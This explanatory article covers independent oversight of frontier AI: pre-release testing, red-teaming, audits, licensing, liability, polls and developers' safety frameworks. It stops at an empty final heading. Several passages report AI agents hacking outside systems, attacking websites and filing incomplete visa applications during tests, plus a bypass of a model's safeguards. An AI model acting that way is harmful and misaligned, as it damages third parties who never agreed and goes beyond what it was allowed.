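# Independent oversight of AI research, AI releases and published AI-generated content

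## What is being overseen, by whom and when?

AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are programs trained on large amounts of text, images and other data. They can write, answer questions, make pictures or carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to use and release. Newspapers, websites and other publishers also mostly decide for themselves which AI-generated text and images to publish.

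Independent oversight means that the people doing the checking can report what they find, and that the party being checked does not employ them, direct them or freely choose them. Under self-regulation, a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. Most arrangements fall between the two, and much of the argument about AI oversight is about where.

Overseers can check the AI system, meaning a model with the software and the company around it, or the content that people make with it.

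### From a training run to a news article

Suppose an American frontier developer plans a new model called Heron. The company decides whether to train it and on what data. An ethics board, a committee that reviews research before it starts or before the results come out, could object at this point if the developer had one with that remit. The developer probably does have a safety framework, a policy it wrote and published on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches certain thresholds.

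Employees use Heron to write code and run experiments before anyone outside the company hears of it. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders see little of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, and that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use only. Tests of public products would miss those systems. A commercial auditor, a firm that examines a company's claims and practices for a fee, could examine this stage if the company gave it access. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture are to have employee-like access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

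The developer's staff then test Heron by giving it questions and scenarios, studying the responses, fixing what they can and testing again. Outsiders may join in if the developer invites them. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have technical staff who test models. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. Nonprofit evaluators do similar work and often specialise; SecureBio, for instance, tests what models can do in biology.

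In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the American centre access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar older agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can study the models' underlying abilities, Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

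These testers can inspect and object, but under voluntary agreements they cannot stop anything. Developers do sometimes act on their objections. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found and that developers fixed before release. A staff member of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

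The company now decides to release Heron and publishes a system card, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. Any outside check up to this point counts as pre-release review, even if the reviewer had no power to hold the model back. A regulator (a public authority that applies a law and can punish breaches) could block the release at this point if the law gave it that power. After release, many more people, including customers, academics and journalists, can try the public version. Earlier checks also start to become outdated as developers change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

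A software firm builds a writing tool on Heron, and a reporter uses the tool to draft an article about a town's drinking water. An editor, who decides what a publication prints, can correct or reject the draft. The publication then carries editorial responsibility, which means that a named person or organisation answers for the article, whoever or whatever wrote it. The editor is an outsider to the developer, but an insider to readers because the publisher employs the editor.

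The platforms come last. These social networks and search engines carry the article to readers and can label it, demote it or take it down. From January 1, 2027, the California AI Transparency Act obliges large online platforms to detect and label machine-readable data showing that content came from AI, according to a January 2026 summary of state laws by the law firm Baker Botts. Readers can complain, and a court can act on a complaint, but by then people have read the article.

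On Heron's path, outsiders have little power early on to stop anything, because those with that power mostly get involved late. Some laws change this for some companies, but the voluntary version is the baseline for judging those laws.

### Why a check on the system does not cover its outputs

Even if the testers found that Heron reliably refuses to help with weapons or hacking, the article can still give the wrong lead level for the town's water or invent a quote from a resident. The testers measured how Heron behaves across a set of prompts, none of which was about this town. More generally, measurements on a model often have only a tenuous relationship to its effects in use, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of checking methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights nonprofit.

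Conversely, a careful editor may catch the lead figure without knowing whether Heron can break into a power company's network. Editors see only what somebody wants to publish, and a person who asks Heron for help with a break-in has no reason to send them the answer.

The two checks also reach different people. Only the developer can retrain Heron, but it cannot read every sentence its customers produce, so it depends on publishers to check what they publish. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar dependence among companies that build products on frontier models. An audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and even an audited model still needs checks in each high-risk setting where people use it.

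American bills tend to cover either AI systems or AI-generated content. Of the bills the consultancy ML Strategies tracked in 2026, the draft Great American AI Act would introduce third-party audits, while the AI Labeling Act would require disclosure of AI-generated content across major platforms.

The two kinds of oversight overlap at one point, the marking of AI-generated content. A marking is a machine-readable signal, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that AI made the content. The company behind the AI system usually has to build it in so that a platform can later read it and show a label, a notice people can see or hear. Even when all of this works, readers learn from the label only that AI had a part in the article, not whether the water is safe.

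### Testing, red-teaming, audit, certification and licensing

People in this field use their terms loosely, and Bogen argues that this leads companies, advocates and lawmakers to expect different things from the same exercise. The answers to three questions clear up most of the confusion: what the checker examines, against what standard, and with what power.

| Practice | What the checker examines | Against what standard | With what power |
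|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Particular features of a model, such as how often it completes a hacking task | A set procedure, with or without a pass mark | None beyond the result |
| Red-teaming | Weak points, which testers look for by attacking the model or its safeguards | Often none in advance | None beyond the findings |
| Audit | A company's claims, records and practices, as well as its systems | Requirements stated beforehand | A reported conclusion that others may act on |
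| Certification | Evidence that a product, process or organisation meets requirements | The requirements of the scheme | To grant, suspend or withdraw a certificate |
| Licensing | Whatever the law names | Conditions set under the law | To forbid release, or to revoke permission later |

The entries for testing, audit and certification follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain for checks on products and organisations of every kind. Under its definitions, only an outside body can certify a product, and the maker's own equivalent statement is called a "declaration". Accreditation is a statement that a testing or auditing body is itself competent, impartial and consistent. A certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own, and its force comes from those who require it, such as a legislature, an insurer or a large customer.

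Red-teaming needs extra care because it can aim either to discover harms that nobody foresaw or to test a particular safeguard. Bogen argues that the first aim requires a broad mix of people who can explore freely in realistic situations. The second calls for specialists and perhaps an exact definition of failure. A developer that hired ten weapons experts can truthfully report that it red-teamed Heron, even if nobody looked for other kinds of harm.

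An audit can cover much more than a test. A test might show how well Heron hacks. An audit could also establish whether the developer protected the model's files from theft, whether the released version was the one it tested, and whether managers followed the safety framework when the results came in. The more the auditors could see, the more anyone can rely on their findings.

The US road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The same public body can therefore test cars and set the standards they must meet. CAISI, by contrast, tests AI models that developers agree to hand over.

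### Who counts as an outsider

Checks are usually classed as first-, second- or third-party. ISO/IEC defines a first-party check as one done by the organisation that provides the product, or by a consultant working on its behalf and under its control. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, a consumer group or a regulator acting to protect consumers. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

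Bogen, following other writers on AI audits, uses "second party" for a reviewer who has a contract with the company under review. A firm that the developer pays to test Heron is a second party by this definition, but under the ISO/IEC definitions it is a first party if the developer controls the work and may be a third party if not. In AI policy, "third-party assessment" often means any review by an outside party, as in CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

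Under that broad usage, a third-party evaluation may be useful without being independent oversight. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers use some outside assessors mainly to add expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, and less to judge whether the developer's safety claims are sound.

An overseer's label is less informative about its independence than who chooses the systems and questions, who controls publication, and whether the overseer hopes for more business. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired an auditing company, made access to the finished report conditional on a legal agreement, and did not state how far it had influenced the wording. Another firm, pymetrics, paid academics through a research grant to their university before they delivered results. The researchers published the contract, audit protocol and budget,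 and the company could remove proprietary information but not findings. The second audit was plainly more independent, but other scholars still criticised it for apparent conflicts of interest.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. NPR found that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. METR added that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Bogen notes that METR has also cautioned against treating its work with developers as meaningful oversight.

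The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complained that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is a little too strong because governments also run tests, though in the United States these too depend on the developers' agreement.

### From self-regulation to a state licence

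In the weakest form of oversight, a company promises to behave well and checks itself. In a stronger form, it promises to bring in an outside evaluator. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a pledge in September 2026 that included working with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". This is still self-regulation if the companies pick the evaluator and can drop the promise.

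Under voluntary government testing, a company cannot choose its tester but can refuse to be tested. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a month later, it had not released the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so the public could not judge the tests.

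State-supervised private auditing falls in the middle of the range. Private firms do the checking, while a public or publicly backed body approves them, sets or approves their standards and can remove bad firms. American company accounts are already audited this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that Congress established in 2002, registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Other proposals would create verification organisations, which are private bodies legally approved to assess AI developers or systems. These proposals would draw on a young industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found existing AI checking work fragmented and largely ad hoc.

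A state licence is the strongest form of oversight, because the developer may not release the model until the government agrees. According to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), the Trump administration was reportedly considering such a requirement for certain frontier models in May 2026, and the director of the National Economic Council compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. The September document signalled that the government would not regulate for now.

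Giving an overseer more power over developers does not make it more independent. In November 2026 two former officials told AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that politics or deference to the industry could alter or mute its findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If Congress gave the centre the power to license models, it could stop Heron's release, but outsiders would still have trouble finding out the reasons for its decision.

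## Why might outside oversight be needed, and what speaks against it?

Outside review takes time and money, so its supporters have to show that developers who decide alone get something wrong or have little reason to get it right. Supporters make several separate claims about this, and a reader can accept one without the others.

### What can go wrong when developers decide alone

Much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, attacked business and government websites during tests of the agents' hacking abilities, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according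 to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Developers bear some of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, but the website owners, who had no say in the tests, are harmed too.

Outsiders also know much less than the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, people inside the company anticipated problems that nobody outside knew enough about to act on.

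A developer that sees a danger may still hurry, because delay gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that every frontier developer works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, according to Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* (2026). Developers do sometimes slow down anyway. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A rule that made every developer wait would make caution easier, because a developer's rivals would have to wait too.

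Finally, an honest and patient developer can still miss things. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, describes how another company found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. One case cannot show how often developers miss things, but it is easy to see why they would, since a proper evaluation may need experts in mental health, privacy and physical safety as well as in hacking. Outsiders help only if they think differently from the developer's staff, and evaluators who trained at the same few companies may miss the same things.

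These claims call for different remedies. If haste were the only problem, a law could require every developer to spend another month testing with its own staff. The argument for outside oversight depends on the claim that developers hide what they know, miss what others would catch, or have too little at stake to test well.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose an outside review would delay the release of Heron, the imaginary model, at a cost of $100 million. Without the review, Heron has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $500 million. The review would halve that chance, preventing $250 million of harm on average. After subtracting the cost of the delay, society would be $150 million better off.

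Now suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of any harm. The review then saves it $25 million on average and costs it $100 million, so it skips the review, even if nobody at the company is reckless or dishonest.

All of these figures are invented, and changing them one at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Society's net gain from the review | Developer's net gain from the review |
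|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | −$75 million |
| The developer bears 40% of the harm | $150 million | $0 |
| The chance of harm is 0.2%, not 1% | −$50 million | −$95 million |
| The review cuts the chance by a tenth, not by half | −$50 million | −$95 million |
| The delay costs $300 million | −$50 million | −$275 million |
| $60 million of the delay cost is sales that go to a rival | $210 million | −$75 million |

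The case for this review depends heavily on the chance of harm, which nobody can measure. For society, the review's benefits equal its costs if that chance is 0.4%. Someone who believes it is 1 in 1,000 should oppose the review, while someone who believes it is 1 in 50 should want it even at four times the price. Much of the disagreement over AI oversight comes from different estimates of this chance, even when people argue about something else.

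The developer and society disagree because the developer bears only part of the harm. Its share may be low because the law does not make it pay, or because it doesn't have the money. A company with $5 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of a $50 billion loss. At that share, the developer would turn down even a perfect review, since removing the risk would save it only $50 million in expected losses.

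Delay also does not harm everyone equally. If customers buy from a rival instead, the developer loses money but society as a whole does not, although the rival's model may bring risks of its own. Delay can harm society more than the developer, for instance if Heron would have helped researchers find a drug sooner.

### The case for self-policing

The Trump administration argues that the companies can be trusted to do most of the oversight themselves. In late September 2026 the president praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called their new pledge, the White House accord, "morally binding", according to NPR. Besides bringing in the outside auditor, the companies are to set up internal controls and form a board committee to read the results. The president also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech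 firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and that the race with China has no second place.

In terms of the Heron example, the administration is claiming that delay costs more than critics think and that developers already bear more of the harm. The second claim has some merit. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that safety is how companies earn trust. If passing a review won Heron's developer more than $75 million in extra profit from cautious customers, it would choose the review without a law requiring it.

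Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and they mostly see what the developer shows them. They also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Robinson called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The administration has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Jay Clayton, who heads its AI task force, said in October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors. The accord remains voluntary, though *Kdo ohlídá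 umělou inteligenci?* (2026), on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that a committee is to meet by January 31, 2027 to judge whether the companies are keeping to it.

### Objections to outside review

Sexton wants to go much further by requiring every frontier model to pass an independent review before it reaches the American public, much as new medicines must. He concedes several of the objections, which makes his memo more useful than most advocacy on either side.

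A review can do harm if people trust it more than it deserves. A hospital might adopt Heron because it holds a certificate, without noticing that the certificate covers only hacking. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Matt O'Shaughnessy, a co-author, adds that companies tend to do the minimum when they submit to a review only because the law requires it. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report state how much the auditors saw and what they assumed, and that its conclusions lapse when those assumptions stop holding. This would help careful readers more than hurried ones, but hurried readers already rely on the developer's own assurances, which are at least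 as easy to misread.

Overseers may also go easy on the companies they check. METR's worry about its own ties to developers applies more widely. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The bond-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for a good rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. A panel advising California's governor suggested in November 2026 that the state consider assigning auditors itself and take away the licences of those that lose their independence. Together these measures would address how auditors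 are paid and chosen, but the law would also have to guarantee them access.

Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them. Sexton puts the American testing centre's budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million AP reported but still small, and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year. Even with more money, it would take time to develop experienced evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators could pool their specialists. If there are still too few reviewers, it would be better to review a few of the riskiest models properly than to review none.

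Another objection is that small companies may be unable to afford oversight. When the Biden administration negotiated voluntary commitments in 2023, some experts and newer competitors worried that the cost of complying with future regulation would help the richest developers push smaller companies out, according to ABC News' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*. A $100 million review would bankrupt a start-up with $80 million in the bank but would be a minor expense for OpenAI, which was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Sexton proposes covering only frontier models, defined by their capability and amount of training. That would exempt most small companies today, but the threshold will need to change as dangerous models become cheaper to build.

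The worry about China is essentially that oversight would take too long. Sexton points out that new frontier models appear every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. A review that took years would give away the American lead, but one that took two or three weeks probably would not, especially if the United States is leading "by a lot", as the president says. American law could also make foreign developers wait before they sell to Americans, though it could not slow them down elsewhere.

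Political interference is a real risk. In June 2026, after officials heard about the hole in Fable 5's safeguards, the government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton asks whether OpenAI would have been treated the same way, given the administration's bad relations with Anthropic. The president has also signed an order against "woke AI" (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025), so an official might plausibly hold back a model over its answers about elections or immigration.

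Sexton replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, and that a law could restrain it by requiring published reasons and time limits. A law could also confine reviewers to dangers such as weapons and hacking. This works fairly well for AI systems but much less well for generated content, because an official who must approve articles before publication is a censor even if the official's instructions are narrow.

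Some developers publish a model's weights, the files of numbers that make it run, which anyone can then download and keep. The government could suspend Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled access to it, but no order can recall an open-weight model. This makes a review before release more valuable when the developer is within the law's reach. But such a review doesn't cover models released in countries that don't require one, so other defences are needed against those models.

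### Liability, insurance, transparency and resilience

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, changes the share of the harm that a developer pays for. If courts made Heron's developer pay for more than 40% of the harm, it would choose the review without any official having to approve anything. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

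However, courts usually act after the damage is done, and victims may struggle to trace it to a particular model. Liability also doesn't help when a developer underestimates the risk. A developer that wrongly puts the chance of harm at 0.1% expects the review to save only $25 million, even if it must pay for all of the harm, so it still decides against the review.

An insurer can correct that mistake if it judges the risk better than the developer does. Suppose the developer is fully liable and buys full cover. Before the insurer adds its own costs and profit, a fair premium would be $500 million without the review and $250 million with it, so the review would save the developer more than it costs. The developer also has to pay the premium now, which is harder to ignore than a remote disaster. But if the developer were liable for only a tenth of the harm, the saving would fall to $25 million.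 Insurers would also need auditors to check the quality of the review, so insurance would create more demand for auditors than it would remove. Some insurers would rather exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on requests for such exclusions and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks.

Requiring developers to publish information costs less than outside inspection. California's panel recommended that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. It also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Such rules would give journalists, customers and lawmakers information they could act on. They cannot replace inspection, because some details would help attackers or competitors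 if published, and only experts can understand others.

Resilience concerns how much harm is done. RAND (2026) defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter's account of a paper by Bernardi and colleagues, gives the examples of a city that can restart its power grid after an attack and a country prepared to rerun an election after a deepfake misleads voters.

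In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want resilience to become central to managing AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on keeping models out of the wrong hands or making every model behave safely. They call resilience the most neglected defence but favour a broad mix of defences. The earlier *AI as Normal Technology* is warier of strong controls, arguing that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

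Better defences would weaken the case for reviewing Heron but might not defeat it. If they cut the possible harm to $25 billion, the review would prevent $125 million of expected harm and still be worth its price, but it would not be if they cut the harm to $15 billion. Defences also help against models that were never reviewed. But power companies, hospitals and taxpayers would have to pay for most of these defences, while the developer kept the profits from an early release.

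### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans are uneasy about AI and doubt that companies will manage it well alone. In the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults on September 16–18 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the US must develop AI faster than China.

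Campaign groups have found even greater distrust, though they have a stake in the results. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, published in December 2025, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams. A July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people for a think tank that favours caution found that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

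Distrust of companies does not imply support for a particular overseer. The closest survey question to a direct one about outside checks comes from a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, in which roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. That result does not show who they think should do the testing. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when 1,001 registered voters were asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the 61% who preferred some part of government were split among three options.

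## Have AI developers kept their own promises?

Before the White House accord of September 2026, AI developers had made several sets of voluntary promises. They made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and another set to the British and South Korean governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most frontier developers have also written their own safety frameworks. Researchers have since scored the companies on these promises and on their general openness. Most of the scores are poor, though a poor score sometimes means only that a company did not publish the relevant information.

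### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the Biden administration's eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, keep model weights secure and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

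In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four questions, one of which was whether the company takes steps to protect children. The researchers then looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

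Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A company scored zero if the researchers found no public evidence, so that 17% doesn't show that most of these companies leave their weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators on weights, so the others could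 probably publish something without making their weights easier to steal.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies seem to have done best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, but half of them automatically got 100% because they make no models that produce sound or pictures. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium, although the researchers could not tell whether anyone shared information about risks there. Meta got the point on protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

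Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments partly described what those companies were doing anyway.

### Are developers becoming more open?

Outsiders can judge most promises only by what companies publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from the sources of training data to the way people use the finished model. They asked the companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then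 fell to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Some of this fall occurred because the index team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies that turned out to be fairly secretive, such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, which the new indicators alone may explain. The losses at OpenAI (14 points), Meta (29) and the French developer Mistral (37) are harder to explain this way. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the index team's summary.

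Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. No developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. A model that has seen a test's questions may score well without having the ability or safety the test is meant to measure, so this omission weakens many of the results companies publish.

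### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. If they could not keep risks below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That wording comes from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework by late 2025.

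Two of the eight, Mistral and China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), are still among the world's better-known developers. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, two years after the summit, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Other companies took longer than they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the Seoul promises, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Meta and xAI now have frameworks.

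So 12 of the 20 kept the simplest part of the promise. Legal requirements don't explain this, because METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 published frameworks in March 2025, one of them a draft, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began only that August. But a few developers had published theirs before Seoul, so the summit was only part of the reason. European and Californian rules have since given companies legal reasons to publish, which makes it harder to tell whether they are keeping a promise or complying with the law.

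A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover the documents, not what the companies do in practice. But the paper also calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better without inventing anything.

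Frameworks score badly partly because they leave the company free to decide later. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable in terms that an outsider could check. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous models, but the company's leaders can decide without it. Frameworks like these make few commitments definite enough for an outsider to show that a company has broken them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that even where the wording is clear, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is following it.

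### How developers rewrote their frameworks

Several developers have also loosened the wording of their promises since first publishing them. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind, and noted a change at Anthropic during their study.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February to August 2025) | Outside red teams test its safeguards | It "may" give outside red teams fuller versions of what it publishes |
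| xAI | It notifies law enforcement immediately | It "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind (version 2 to version 3) | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold without a number |
| Google DeepMind | It names three councils that govern safety decisions | It refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors | It can weigh how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models |
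| Anthropic (to version 3) | It promises to pause even if others do not | It drops that promise |

A company that loosens its published policy hasn't necessarily loosened its practice. It may have learned that an early threshold made no sense, or tightened its internal rules while simplifying the public ones. Anthropic published long reasons for its change, which outsiders can at least dispute. Stelling and colleagues found no such explanation from xAI or Google DeepMind for most of the changes in the table, so readers have to guess whether those companies learned something or just wanted fewer constraints.

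The promise to pause matters most, because it is the part of a framework that would delay a dangerous model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this promise by June 2026. Anthropic now says it will consider a pause, depending in part on what its competitors do, and OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.

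A serious argument for these conditions is that if only the most careful developer stops, it falls behind and less careful companies produce roughly the same dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum has made a version of this argument against fixed thresholds. But if every company measures itself against the others, each can relax its standards because another did so first. The conditions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies said they would not develop a model whose risks they could not control, whatever others did. Because each company sets its own thresholds, it can raise them to avoid openly breaking that promise.

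In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that they would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of them committed to pausing first, defined what would start a pause, or said who would decide when it was over.

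### What the Safety Index grades mean

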